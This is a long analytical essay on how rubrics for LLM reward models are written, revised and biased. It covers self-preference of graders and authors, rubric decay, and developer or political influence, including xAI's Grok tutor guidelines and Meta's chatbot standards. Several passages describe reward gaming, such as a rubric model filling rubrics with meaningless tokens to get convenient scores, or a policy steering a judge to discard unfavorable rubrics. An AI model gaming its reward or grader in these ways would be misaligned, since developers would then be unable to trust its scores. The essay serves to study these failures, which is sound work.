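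The author sees the prompt but not the two responses, so it can't copy the old verdicts and can learn only tendencies that hold across many pairs. If the old rubrics' mistakes are random, they will largely cancel out and the author may still improve. But if the mistakes have a common cause, such as a preference for long answers, the new rubrics will probably strengthen it.

After 500 policy updates, RACE's policy averaged 73.0% on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for EvoLM's. RACE's rubrics also chose the right response more often on RewardBench 2 (49.2% to 46.0%), with a smaller lead when GPT-5.4 did the grading. RewardBench 2's labels come from outside the training loop, so the new rubrics weren't just magnifying arbitrary preferences. But none of the experiments changed only the method of ordering pairs, so RACE might have done even better with a more trustworthy judge of which response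 should win.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the order of responses from existing preference labels. Its system, Rubric-ARM, alternates between training a rubric author and a grader, and rewards both when the grader picks the response labeled as preferred. The policy is trained later and doesn't affect the order. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, Rubric-ARM scored 56.1% on RewardBench 2, well above RACE, but the policy it trained averaged only 70.8%. Its lead on RewardBench 2 may be partly due to its grader, which had also learned from the labels. Outside labels keep the policy's habits from influencing the criteria, but the criteria may still not address what the policy currently gets wrong.

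### Criteria that lose their meaning

A rubric author can also earn its reward by writing text that no longer works as a list of criteria. The risk is greater when the same model writes the rubric and scores the response, because the model can come to use the text in ways a human reader wouldn't understand.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARCO*, designed their training with this risk in mind. Their policy answers questions by searching for information in several steps. A separate rubric model writes three criteria for each step and scores the step against them. The two models start from the same base model and learn from the same attempts, but they don't share weights during training. If $s_t$ is the score for step *t*, and *R* is 1 when the final answer is correct and 0 when it is wrong, the rubric model tries to minimize

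$$\Big(\sum_t s_t - R\Big)^2 + \lambda D$$

The first term penalizes any gap between the sum of the step scores and the final result, which discourages general leniency. If a failed attempt has three steps and each scores 0.5, the total is 1.5 and the penalty is 2.25. In the second term, *D* measures how far the wording of the rubrics has moved from the language the model learned before this stage of training, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without it, according to Tian and colleagues, the model could fill its rubrics with meaningless tokens that happen to produce convenient scores.

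They give this as their reason for the penalty but don't report a run without it, so we don't know whether the rubrics would have decayed. The penalty also protects the wording better than the substance, since a criterion can be fluent, close to the original style and still wrong. A correct total doesn't ensure that the right steps get the credit either. The score for the final answer was a good guide to whether an attempt had succeeded, but the scores for individual searches were only slightly better than chance.

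EvoLM directly shows a milder kind of decay, in which rubrics lose the right format. In every variant, at least 85% of the rubrics had the right format at the start. Without a formatting reward, the share fell by step 1,000 to 67% in a variant that rewarded the size of the gap between responses, and to 23% in one that rewarded only the correct order. With the formatting reward, the share was 99%.

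EvoLM's criteria also became more specific with training, and models other than the rubric author's own small grader could usually apply them. With Qwen3-8B as grader, the trained model's rubrics scored 62.4% on RewardBench 2, compared with 39.7% for the untrained model's. With Mistral-7B as grader, the trained model's rubrics did slightly worse than the untrained model's, so the criteria seem to have worked best within the Qwen family.

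RLCER's criteria fared worse in the same experiments. When Li and colleagues trained their own version for comparison, the share of criteria that were only short labels rose from 15.3% to 28.1%. They trained it on mathematics but examined its rubrics on many kinds of prompts, which may explain part of the increase. Vague labels leave more to the grader's discretion, though they aren't necessarily easy to satisfy.

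### Changing the wording but keeping the requirement

*MetaRubric* revises criteria in response to the policy's mistakes without rewarding anyone for the revisions. The paper acknowledges that an author who works from the policy's responses may drift toward what the policy already does, so it keeps the initial rubric as a permanent reference for what each criterion means.

After each training stage, a model reads some of the policy's responses and may propose new wording for an ambiguous criterion. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location," so that a general remark about regional differences no longer earns credit. The system accepts the change only if it brings grading closer to a reference panel's judgments on a separate set of responses and a reviewer confirms that the original requirement is intact.

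The system also changes the weights. It groups similar criteria and multiplies the starting weight of each group by $e^{\tau}$, where τ begins at zero and changes after every stage:

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + \eta\,(L - \bar{L})$$

*L* is how often the policy fails the group's criteria, $\bar{L}$ is the average across groups, and η sets the size of the change. If the policy fails one group 60% of the time against an average of 40%, and η is 0.5, τ rises by 0.1 and the weight by about 11%. A self-serving author would instead reduce the weight of criteria the policy often fails. Limits on τ prevent an optional criterion from outweighing an essential one. But the rule doesn't account for why the policy fails, so a badly designed criterion may gain weight along with an important one.

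Even with these safeguards, the system revised 45.2% of the HealthBench criteria and 60.6% of those for a set of dental X-ray tasks in the runs with Qwen3-4B. But if the original requirements left something out, a rule that preserves them also preserves that omission.

### Freezing against revising

Several of these papers compare changing criteria with fixed ones, and the changing criteria come out ahead each time.

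| Source and test | Fixed criteria | Changing criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, average of twelve benchmarks | 68.3 | 69.3 |
| Tian and colleagues, HotpotQA with Qwen3-4B | 38.0 | 42.8 |
| *MetaRubric*, HealthBench-Hard with Qwen3-4B | 9.9 | 13.0 |
| *MetaRubric*, dental X-ray questions with Qwen3-VL-4B | 22.0 | 26.4 |

The evidence for revising rubrics is weaker than it appears in the table. Li and colleagues found a difference of only one point. Tian and colleagues' fixed version used the same three criteria for every step of every question, so it lacked both tailored criteria and revision. The results in *MetaRubric* come from single runs, and a different training algorithm with a fixed rubric scored 13.3 on HealthBench-Hard, slightly more than the full system.

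A compromise would be to let the rubric evolve in one run, have people review it, and then freeze it for a second run so that the new policy can't change it. This worked badly in *MetaRubric*, where a policy trained on the final rubric from the start scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, barely above the untrained model's 8.8 and below the 10.6 achieved by ordinary training on the initial rubric. Criteria that address the mistakes a policy makes late in training may be poorly suited to an untrained one. EvoLM had more encouraging results from freezing the trained rubric author instead. Li and colleagues used it to train two new policies, which scored about a point higher than policies trained with GPT-4.1's rubrics. The frozen author could still write a new rubric for each prompt, which may be why it transferred better than a fixed rubric.

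Saturation by itself also doesn't force a developer to change the criteria. EvoLM's training discards any prompt on which all the responses tie, and keeps sampling until it has 64 usable prompts. The same approach would work with a frozen rubric. It takes extra computation, and more of it as usable prompts become rarer, but it gives the policy no access to its criteria.

Revising the rubric also means that scores from different stages of training no longer measure the same thing. If a policy's score under a frozen rubric rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the policy either meets more of the same criteria or has learned to fool the grader. Under a changing rubric, the criteria may also have become easier. A falling score is just as ambiguous. In RLCER it was a good sign, but Sheng and colleagues could tell only because they had correct answers to compare it with. The score might also have fallen if the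 criteria had become arbitrary.

Frequent revision is easiest to justify where a developer can check answers, because a bad criterion will soon stop predicting which answers are correct. Advice and essays are harder to check, and a method that relies on newer responses or old rubrics lets the model's past behavior define what counts as better. The developer then has more reason to revise slowly, rank responses using people's judgments or outside labels, and keep scoring the policy under the original rubric. If the score rises under the new criteria and falls under the old ones, people who have seen neither rubric should compare the responses before training continues.

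## Rubrics written in advance by related models

A developer can prevent a policy from influencing the criteria it is trained on by having a different model write them before training starts. That model is often related to the policy, such as an earlier version of it, a sibling from the same developer, or a teacher whose answers it learned to imitate. The two models may therefore favor the same qualities in an answer and miss the same faults.

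Related models also help to write broader rules. Anthropic's 2026 constitution sets out how its Claude models should think and behave, and Anthropic says that several Claude models gave feedback on drafts and often supplied first-draft text. It also says that it doesn't treat Claude's endorsement of the document as strong evidence that it is right, because training on the document shapes that endorsement. A related model's approval of a rubric calls for similar caution, since the same training may have shaped both that model's preferences and the policy's.

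### How shared tastes affect training

Suppose the models in one family tend to end medical answers with a long list of warning signs. If a model from that family is asked what a good answer contains, it may well include such a list. Under GRPO, this criterion's effect on a related policy depends on how consistently the policy already writes these lists. If all eight responses to a prompt have one, the criterion raises every score equally and doesn't affect training. If six of the eight have one and the responses are otherwise equal, those six get an advantage of about +0.58 and the other two get about −1.73, so training makes the lists nearly universal.

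Such a criterion also distorts comparisons between models. If a developer scores the policy and a model from another family on the same rubric, the policy gets points for its lists that the other model may not get, whether or not the lists help patients.

An omitted criterion can do as much damage. Suppose neither the author nor the policy usually detects when an answer recommends a drug dose without asking about kidney disease. The rubric won't mention the problem, so answers that omit the question lose no points. If those answers are also more direct, and the rubric rewards directness, training will favor them. This omission is harder for reviewers to spot than a criterion that rewards long lists, because they need some medical knowledge to see that the question about kidney disease is missing.

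### Related raters and graders

Most of the evidence on related models concerns those that judge responses or supply training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained small "student" models on the answers. The three teachers also served as raters, choosing the better of two students' responses. For students A and B, the researchers calculated

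$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{AA}-\bar W_A}{\bar W_A}+\frac{W_{BB}-\bar W_B}{\bar W_B}\right]$$

Here $W_{AA}$ is the share of comparisons that student A wins when its own teacher is the rater, and $\bar W_A$ is the average of that share and the share A wins when B's teacher is the rater. The terms for B are defined the same way. If each student wins 60% of the time with its own teacher and 40% with the other's, the score is 20%. The researchers then varied how the raters were related to the models that wrote the training data.

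| Rater's relation to the model that wrote the training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the rater's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| The writer had learned from the rater's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The inheritance rows are the most relevant to a teacher that writes rubrics. A rater's preferences passed through two rounds of imitation, from rater to writer and from writer to student, with little loss. The low score in the last row is harder to interpret because the raters there were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which may have been less sensitive to style.

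All of these scores come from one pair of teachers, GPT-4o and Gemini, and one student model. When the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama, the average score was −0.1% with one student model and 1.7% with another. Either these two teachers had similar preferences as raters, or neither was much biased toward its own student. The fact that two models come from different developers, as these do, is therefore weak evidence that their preferences differ.

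The raters favored their own students' responses even though they could identify them only at roughly chance level. In a later test, rewriting the responses to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. These results fit a shared taste better than deliberate favoritism. The score also fell, from 23.6% to 5.2%, when the teacher only chose between responses instead of writing them, so a policy probably shares more with an author whose text it has imitated than with one whose judgments it has learned from.

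Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, kept the rubrics fixed and varied the grader. They measured self-preference bias, a model's tendency to overrate its own outputs, with the ratio

$$\frac{\text{share of its own failed criteria that the grader passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failed criteria that it passes}}$$

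If a grader wrongly passes 6% of the criteria that its own responses fail and 4% of the criteria that unrelated models' responses fail, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, however lenient the grader is overall.

The bias appeared even where a program could check the criteria. On simple instructions such as "no commas," 11 of 12 graders had ratios above 1, though only two were clearly above it. On programming problems, where each criterion was whether the code would pass a particular test, GPT-5's ratio was 20. GPT-5 judged correctly about 97% of the time, so the ratio compares small error rates. But it stayed above 7 in the three hardest of four difficulty bands, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. A likely reason is that a model that misunderstands a problem when writing code misunderstands it again when checking the code. A rubric author with the same misunderstanding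 might write it into the criteria.

On HealthBench, which has no answer key, Pombal and colleagues compared each grader's scores with a majority vote of five models. Compared with how they scored other models, Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by about 11 points out of 100 and GPT-5 by nearly 5. Seven of the twelve graders overrated themselves, but the other five underrated themselves. The two Llama models were less likely to mark their own failures as passes than to do so for unrelated models.

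Some of Gemma's 11 points probably reflect inaccurate grading. A grader that makes many mistakes narrows the differences between models, which helps weak ones. Two unrelated Qwen graders also overrated Gemma 3 4B, by 4 to 5 points. GPT-5's bonus is more worrying. Inaccurate grading is unlikely to explain it, because GPT-5 was a fairly accurate grader and slightly underrated weak models such as Gemma 3 4B.

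Newer graders may be less biased toward their own model's answers when they follow a rubric. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), graders based on 5.6 Luna gave Luna's answers an average score of 0.874 and Sonnet 5's answers 0.886. Graders based on Sonnet 5 gave the same two sets 0.861 and 0.864. Both scored Sonnet's answers higher, but Sonnet's lead was larger when Luna was the grader, whereas self-preference would have made it smaller. The comparison covers only one model from each of two families, so it doesn't rule out self-preference in other models.

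The bias has not disappeared from newer models in general. Epoch AI found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that recent models preferred their own output to better human work. That finding compares models with people, so the same models might also have preferred an unrelated model's output to the human work.

### Tests that favor the model that wrote them

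A rubric author decides what to test and leaves the grading to someone else. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) separated these jobs in a translation study, *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language pair, and all three translated every text. A scoring system unrelated to any of them then rated the translations.

When an independent rater judged the translations of texts in less widely used languages such as Bemba and Aymara, each model ranked between 0.09 and 0.24 places higher, out of three, on texts it had written than on the others' texts. The advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places when the model that wrote the texts also rated the translations.

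The advantage from writing the test nearly vanished when the models wrote in English. The researchers attribute the difference to language skill, because each model fell back on its own narrow, repetitive patterns in languages it knew poorly and then translated those patterns better than its rivals did. If the same holds for rubrics, related authors should cause the most trouble in specialized subjects the model family knows badly, and less in everyday English conversation.

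Xu, Agrawal and their co-authors also found that models adjusted the test to what they could do. When Gemini wrote a Bemba text along with its English translation, its later translations of such texts had an average error score of 2.73, compared with 8.49 when it wrote only the Bemba. Developers often ask a model for both a reference answer and a rubric. That model might similarly leave out requirements that its own answer can't meet, which would benefit a related policy.

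In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied tests with set answers, which can be scored without relying on a grader's preferences. Seven models wrote tests in mathematics and general knowledge, and all seven took them. The researchers divided each model's accuracy by the group's average accuracy, then compared this ratio with the model's ratio on a test written by people. On average, a model's ratio was higher on its own test than on the human-written one, by 0.10 in mathematics and 0.06 in general knowledge. A model that matched the group average on the human-written mathematics test would score about 10% above the group average on a mathematics test it had written.

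Yuan and his co-authors attribute most of this bias to wrong answer keys, which accounted for 67% of it in mathematics and 80% in general knowledge. A model that marks a wrong answer as correct will often give the same wrong answer when it takes the test. Most of the rest came from the choice of topics, and the style of the questions accounted for 15% and 9%, respectively. The exact shares are uncertain, partly because o3-mini stood in for human annotators in some of the comparisons. But the order of the causes suggests that a rubric criterion that states a wrong fact may favor a related policy more than a criterion that rewards a familiar style.

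### An experiment that varies only the rubric's author

No published experiment seems to test whether model-written rubrics favor the author's own model family under an independent grader. Some studies come close. *GenRubric* (2026) describes scoring the same responses to 700 questions in health, finance, law and research with rubrics from several models and from experts. The researchers measured how closely each author's ranking matched the experts', and the main conclusions held when they changed the grader. *Rubricon* describes a similar comparison on four benchmarks. Neither comparison shows whether an author's errors helped models from its own family.

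The test for shared preferences described earlier applies each author's rubrics to responses from several model families. Settling this question would also require rubrics from human experts and a grader from a family unrelated to any of the authors. No author should see the responses. With two families, A and B, the results might look like these invented ones.

| Rubric author | A's responses | B's responses | A's lead |
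|---|---|---|---|
| Model from family A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Model from family B | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Human experts | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.06 |

Family A leads under every author's rubrics, but its lead is 0.04 larger under its own than under the experts', and 0.04 smaller under B's. Without the experts' row, we would know that A's lead differs by 0.08 between the two models' rubrics, but not which rubrics were biased. A grader that favors A's style would raise A's lead in all three rows, so most of its bias would cancel when we compare them.

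To find blind spots, the researchers could have other experts list the serious faults in each family's responses without seeing the rubrics. Suppose family A's rubrics penalize 50% of family B's faults but only 30% of A's own, and B's rubrics show the reverse. Swapping authors would then help, because the blind spots would be specific to each family, but it wouldn't help if both authors missed the same faults.

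A biased score doesn't prove that training on it makes answers worse, so the final step would be to train one copy of a policy with rubrics from a related model and another copy with rubrics from an unrelated model. The two sets of rubrics should agree equally well with the experts' rubrics, because otherwise any difference in the answers might come from one model being better at writing rubrics. People would then compare the two copies' answers without knowing which copy wrote which.

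### What model-written rubrics leave out

Models often leave criteria out of the rubrics they write, even when they are unrelated to the model being trained. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of responses, each with one response that people had preferred. Human annotators wrote a short rubric for each prompt without seeing the responses. Seven models then judged the pairs with no rubric, with their own rubric, and with the human one.

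DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the better response 38.8% of the time without a rubric, 57.8% with its own and 84.9% with the human-written one. For all seven models, from four developers, accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with the human rubric than with the model's own. Only the rubric changed, so the models were evidently much better at applying good criteria than at writing them.

The researchers also compared the generated criteria with the human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of each method's criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. One prompt asked how much "120000 for 30 year" would yield in savings but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it rewarded a response that made up a rate of 3% and penalized one that asked.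 If a policy shared the rubric-writing model's tendency to guess, training on this rubric would strengthen that tendency.

RubricBench probably overstates how bad model-written rubrics are on ordinary prompts, because its designers picked difficult pairs. In many pairs the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident, which is why some models did worse than chance without a rubric. Even when model-written rubrics are worse for judging responses, they may not be equally worse for training. In the HealthBench experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a policy trained with model-written rubrics based on reference answers did about as well as one trained with physicians' rubrics.

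Sampling more rubrics didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Increasing the number of human criteria from two to eight raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 75.4% to 85.3%. If a model omits a requirement from its first few rubrics, it seems unlikely to include it in later ones.

A poor rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, had two small models judge pairs of responses with rubrics that the same base models had written. Most of the rubrics barely changed the verdicts. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 61.0% without a rubric, 74.7% with rubrics that GPT-5 rated as good and 49.3% with those it rated as bad. GPT-5 knew which response was better when it rated the rubrics, which partly accounts for the link between its ratings and accuracy. The bad rubrics still led the model to wrong answers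 on pairs it would otherwise have judged correctly.

Kawabata and Sugawara trained the judging model to decide whether a rubric was misleading and, if so, to ignore it. This raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 74.7% to 78.5%. It also gave the judge back some of the discretion that the rubric was meant to remove. A policy could then gain by producing responses that lead the judge to reject an unfavorable rubric, though these experiments didn't test for that.

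Even a complete rubric may mean different things to different graders. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) asked five models to write criteria and score text with them. When a model used its own criteria, its scores with and without examples showed roughly 70–90% agreement in most cases. When other models applied GPT-4o's or Llama's criteria to conversations, their scores also agreed fairly well. For summaries of biomedical papers, that agreement nearly disappeared, even on basic criteria such as accuracy.

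The models may have disagreed because their knowledge of biomedicine differed, since their scores also matched human scores poorly in that field when they used human criteria. Their own criteria were broad headings, such as "coherence" and "coverage," which leave much to the grader's judgment. Narrow yes-or-no criteria should transfer better. But where the criteria are vague, a grader related to the rubric's author may be the only one that applies them as the author would, and that grader may also favor the policy.

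### Choosing a more independent author

The simplest remedy is to have a model from another family write the rubric. This should remove any tilt that belongs to one family, but the near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama suggests that some families differ very little. Developers rarely disclose what they trained on, so an apparently unrelated author may have learned from the same synthetic text as the policy. A developer could run the crossed test on a few hundred prompts to measure each candidate author's tilt, then choose one based on the results.

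Agreement between model families isn't proof that a rubric is sound, either. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three leading models rate the output of 32 others. The raters' rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual responses correlated at only 0.72. The researchers found that the raters relied on the same surface features, and that giving them a common rubric structure alone restored 62% of their agreement.

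A rubric writer's skill can matter more than how distantly it is related to the model using the rubrics. In Kawabata and Sugawara's experiments, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy rose from 74.7% to 75.6% with its own rubrics and to 78.4% with rubrics from Qwen3-32B, a larger model in the same family. Replacing Qwen3-32B with a weak model from another family might remove a small bias but cause the rubrics to omit many criteria.

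Combining rubrics from several models helps if the models omit different criteria. Suppose each of three models misses 40% of the necessary criteria. If their omissions are independent, the combined rubric misses only 0.4³ = 6.4%. But if all three miss the same 30% and only their other omissions are independent, the combined rubric still misses just over 30%. The consistent gap in RubricBench makes large shared omissions plausible, although Zhang and colleagues didn't report whether the models missed the same criteria.

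How a developer combines the rubrics also matters. Keeping only the criteria that at least two of the three authors propose would leave 35% missing even if the authors' omissions were independent, which is only slightly better than using a single author. Keeping every proposal preserves unusual criteria that only one author noticed, but it also keeps each author's irrelevant criteria, which someone then has to remove.

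Several models writing a test together can correct factual errors more reliably than one, because one model's wrong answer will often conflict with the others'. Yuan and colleagues had their models pool topics, rephrase one another's questions and check one another's answers, and gave less weight to tests whose results differed from the combined result. This reduced self-bias to almost zero and raised the correlation with human-made tests from 0.655 to 0.833. Panels of graders also help, but in Pombal and colleagues' experiments, a panel from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it.

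Human-written criteria are the best protection against omissions that models have in common, and RubricBench provides the strongest evidence for this. They don't protect against a biased grader, since GPT-5 overrated itself under criteria written by HealthBench's physicians. They also cost far more, so a developer may want people to write only part of each rubric. Of the five methods Zhang and colleagues compared, the one that started from broad criteria chosen by people recovered the most human requirements. *RubricRAG* (2026) describes giving the rubric author human-written rubrics for similar questions. This brought scores closer to those from human rubrics than the other methods tested did, but the agreement was only moderate.

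People's time is probably best spent on what the models leave out. Experts could list the most serious ways an answer might fail before they see any model's rubric, and a model could then turn the list into detailed criteria. If the experts start by editing a finished rubric, they may improve the wording of thirty criteria and never notice that the question about kidney disease is missing.

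## How developers and outside parties shape the criteria

Even experts usually write rubrics to a developer's instructions, and the developer's owners, managers and customers can work out which criteria would suit them and argue for them. So influence in the economists' sense is easier to imagine when the criteria are written than in the training loop. Such influence is also easy to confuse with ordinary management, because every developer has to decide how its model should behave.

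### Ways to tilt a rubric

A developer can favor a behavior by adding a criterion or by dropping one, and outsiders are much less likely to notice a dropped one. Suppose a company earns a commission on hotels booked through its travel assistant. A new criterion, "recommends a specific hotel," might look odd to anyone who read the rubric. If the company instead deletes "mentions cheaper places to stay," training no longer rewards the assistant for mentioning them, and readers can't detect the change from the remaining criteria. A developer can also reverse which of two answers scores higher by changing only the criteria's weights, as in the earlier example of accuracy and caveats.

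The choice of prompts matters as much as the criteria. "Answers directly, without hedging" and "presents several viewpoints" are both reasonable requirements. But if a developer applies the first to questions about one political party's scandals and the second to questions about the other's, the policy learns to be blunt about one party and gentle about the other. The mix of prompts can also determine which model appears better. Suppose model A scores 0.8 on coding questions and 0.5 on legal ones, while model B scores 0.6 and 0.7. Both average 0.65 if the two types of question are equally common, but A leads by 0.74 to 0.62 if 80% of the questions are about coding.

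A developer that revises a rubric after seeing the scores can gain an advantage even if every edit is honest. For example, its model's lead over a rival might vary independently across ten equally good drafts, following a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer kept the draft with the largest lead, that lead would be about 3 points on average, and the developer could sincerely defend its choice because the drafts are equally good.

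### Would the author choose the same criteria blind?

A useful test of a criterion is whether its author would choose it without knowing which model, product or party would gain from it. This is close to Milgrom and Roberts's point that attempts to influence rules should waste few resources when nobody can predict who will benefit.

A developer that wants cautious medical answers passes if it would want the same caution from a competitor's model. The travel company fails if it deleted the criterion about cheaper hotels to protect its commission. Many cases are mixed. Short answers cost less to produce, but many readers also prefer them, so a developer that rewards brevity may have both reasons and may not know which one was decisive.

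Nobody outside the company can observe an author's motives, but a few checks can provide indirect evidence of them. Reviewers can swap the names of parties or products in a prompt and see whether the author would still apply the same criteria. The developer can also have authors finish a rubric before seeing any model's scores and record a reason for each criterion.

A criterion can pass the test even if it affects one side more than the other. A penalty for false claims about elections takes more points from whichever side makes more of them, but an author could want the penalty without knowing which side that is. A criterion that passes can still be wrong, because people can sincerely hold harmful values.

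### Political instructions to raters

The best-documented political case is Elon Musk's company xAI, which employs "tutors" to rate answers from its chatbot, Grok. *Inside Grok's war on woke* (Business Insider, 2025) draws on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. New tutors had to study ten principles, including "be unbiased" and "do not moralize, preach, or judge." xAI also told them to look out for "woke ideology" and gave them sample answers, each labeled as a shining example or a violation.

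The principles would mostly pass the test as worded, but some of the sample ratings are more doubtful. One answer affirmed that people can be racist against white people, then added context about systemic racism. xAI labeled it a violation because the "however" weakened what should have been "a hard yes." Yet xAI also labeled an answer a violation for leaving context out, because it listed what the US government was doing about the border without including the government's critics.

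xAI could reply that the first question has a yes-or-no answer and the second concerns a disputed policy. To check that defense, someone would need to see how xAI rated added context on a yes-or-no question whose plain answer is awkward for conservatives. The samples didn't all lean one way, since xAI praised an answer that criticized the "one-drop rule," an old American rule that classed anyone with a single Black ancestor as Black. Four workers thought the training heavily favored right-wing beliefs, while another, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, called it "very normal work."

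xAI set these criteria itself, and the pressure came from its owner, who had publicly promised a chatbot free of political correctness. A researcher who spoke to Business Insider, Otto Kässi, saw a commercial motive too, because the approach distinguished Grok from its competitors. This makes it mainly a case of a developer choosing the behavior it wants, without an outside lobbyist. The instructions did enter the work of producing training feedback, since tutors used them to judge and adjust Grok's answers. But nobody outside xAI has shown how much that feedback changed the model. The principles also had no weights, so tutors kept a good deal of discretion.

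In other episodes at xAI, it is clearer who stood to gain but less clear whether training was involved. Fortune (2025) reported in February that xAI had admitted Grok was blocking results about misinformation from Musk and Donald Trump. xAI's chief engineer blamed the blocking on an employee who had come from OpenAI. A rule that protects two named people plainly fails the test. Musk later scolded Grok for citing Media Matters, a watchdog group he was suing, and told it "You are being updated this week," according to Musk Watch. This shows that Musk wanted a change, but not whether xAI used training to make it.

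Apple's case is weaker evidence of influence. Politico compared two sets of guidelines for contractors who assess Apple's models, one in use from 2024 and one issued in March 2025, after Trump returned to office. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* recounts that Apple had removed sections on intolerance and systemic racism and had added diversity policies, vaccines and elections to a list of sensitive topics. The new version also called for closer attention to answers about Trump's supporters and Apple. It gave contractors more detail on Trump-related questions without changing how the model should treat him.

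Apple called claims that it had shifted its approach "completely false," though it didn't deny the specific edits. Its contractor, Transperfect, said it had received more than 70 updates in a year and that none had changed any policy. Apple wrote the guidelines, and no published evidence shows that anyone in government asked for the edits. Companies were under political attack over diversity policies at the time, so Apple may have made the edits to avoid trouble, without being asked. Apple also said that it trains its models itself and that vendors evaluate them, so it isn't clear that the contractors' judgments were used in training.

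### Meta's standards for chatbots

Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards," a document of more than 200 pages, defined which chatbot behavior staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's products. A Reuters investigation, which Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* in August 2025, found that the standards allowed romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. When Reuters asked about the passages, Meta removed them and said they had been erroneous and inconsistent with its policies.

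No published evidence shows who wanted this rule or why. Someone may have wanted to make chatbots more engaging, but a careless author with nothing to gain could have written the same rule, and it would have been just as harmful. Asking who gains from a rule can help detect self-interest but not carelessness, so a developer also needs people to review what the criteria would allow.

Meta was under outside political pressure by then. The Decoder (2025) reports that the company hired a right-wing activist to address complaints about "woke AI," but no evidence links him to these standards. Pressure from reporters did demonstrably change the standards, and it improved them.

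The link to training is stronger than in Apple's case because guiding training was one of the document's stated purposes. That purpose still doesn't show that the company rewarded the behavior. The standards set a limit on acceptable output and distinguished acceptable from "ideal or even preferable" output. A developer can use such a limit to filter out bad answers without training the model to give answers close to that limit.

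### The US government as a customer

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and must be neutral and nonpartisan. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), head of the Office of Management and Budget, directed agencies to put the principles into new contracts. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) issued mandatory rules for its own purchases, including contractual safeguards.

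Here the White House both set the principles and pressed developers to adopt them, but developers still decide how to turn them into criteria. The principles are worded neutrally, since neutrality and truthfulness would apply equally to answers that favored either party. The order's title is less neutral because it names one side's ideology as the problem. An agency could also make a neutral principle partisan by acting only on complaints from one side. Vought's guidance provides one protection by allowing agencies to ask vendors for the results of bias tests that use pairs of political prompts.

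A buyer that openly states its requirements differs from a lobbyist who seeks a private favor, and an elected government has some right to decide what it pays for. But training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a developer may prefer to apply the same criteria to the model it sells to the public. Other customers would then be using a model trained under criteria they had no part in choosing.

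No one has shown that the order has changed any training rubric. A vendor could try to comply by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions a deployed model receives before a user's message. Agencies may ask about system prompts and about training that affects factual accuracy, but Vought told them to avoid requiring sensitive technical data where practicable. The neutrality principle exempts ideological judgments that are "readily accessible to the end user," which gives developers a reason to disclose them. Under the guidance, agencies may also ask vendors what they changed to satisfy other governments.

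### What rubric writers are paid to produce

Developers hire many rubric writers through intermediaries such as Mercor. In a standing listing, *Rubrics Writer / Auditor*, Mercor tells designers that their standards will "become the rubric that frontier AI is graded against." Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor's advertised rates in January ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Mercor put the average at $86 and said it paid out about $2 million a day, which would cover roughly 23,000 hours of work at that rate.

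Writers paid by the hour have no direct stake in which model scores well. Their stronger incentive is probably to stay on the project. A contractor writing for Longreads (2026) describes being hired for and dropped from seven projects between February and April 2026, always abruptly and without explanation. Mercor responded that it tries to give as much notice as possible. A writer who can lose work this way has more reason to produce what reviewers accept than to argue that the client's instructions are slanted.

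Contractors also work under "hefty non-disclosure agreements," according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), so a writer who objected would find it hard to tell anyone outside. Contractors often don't know which developer they are working for, so the secrecy also happens to keep them from deliberately favoring its product. The developer's preferences can still reach the rubric through the instructions.

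Published projects give some idea of what clients accept. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers finance and law, each criterion had to test one thing, and most readers had to be able to agree on whether a response met it. For *Xpertbench* (2026), experts refined criteria that a model had drafted. Another expert then reviewed the criteria and sent faulty ones back to the writer until they were fixed. In the procedure for *FinProBench* (2026), a set of financial tasks, two evaluators score the same work, and developers revise or remove criteria on which the evaluators disagree.

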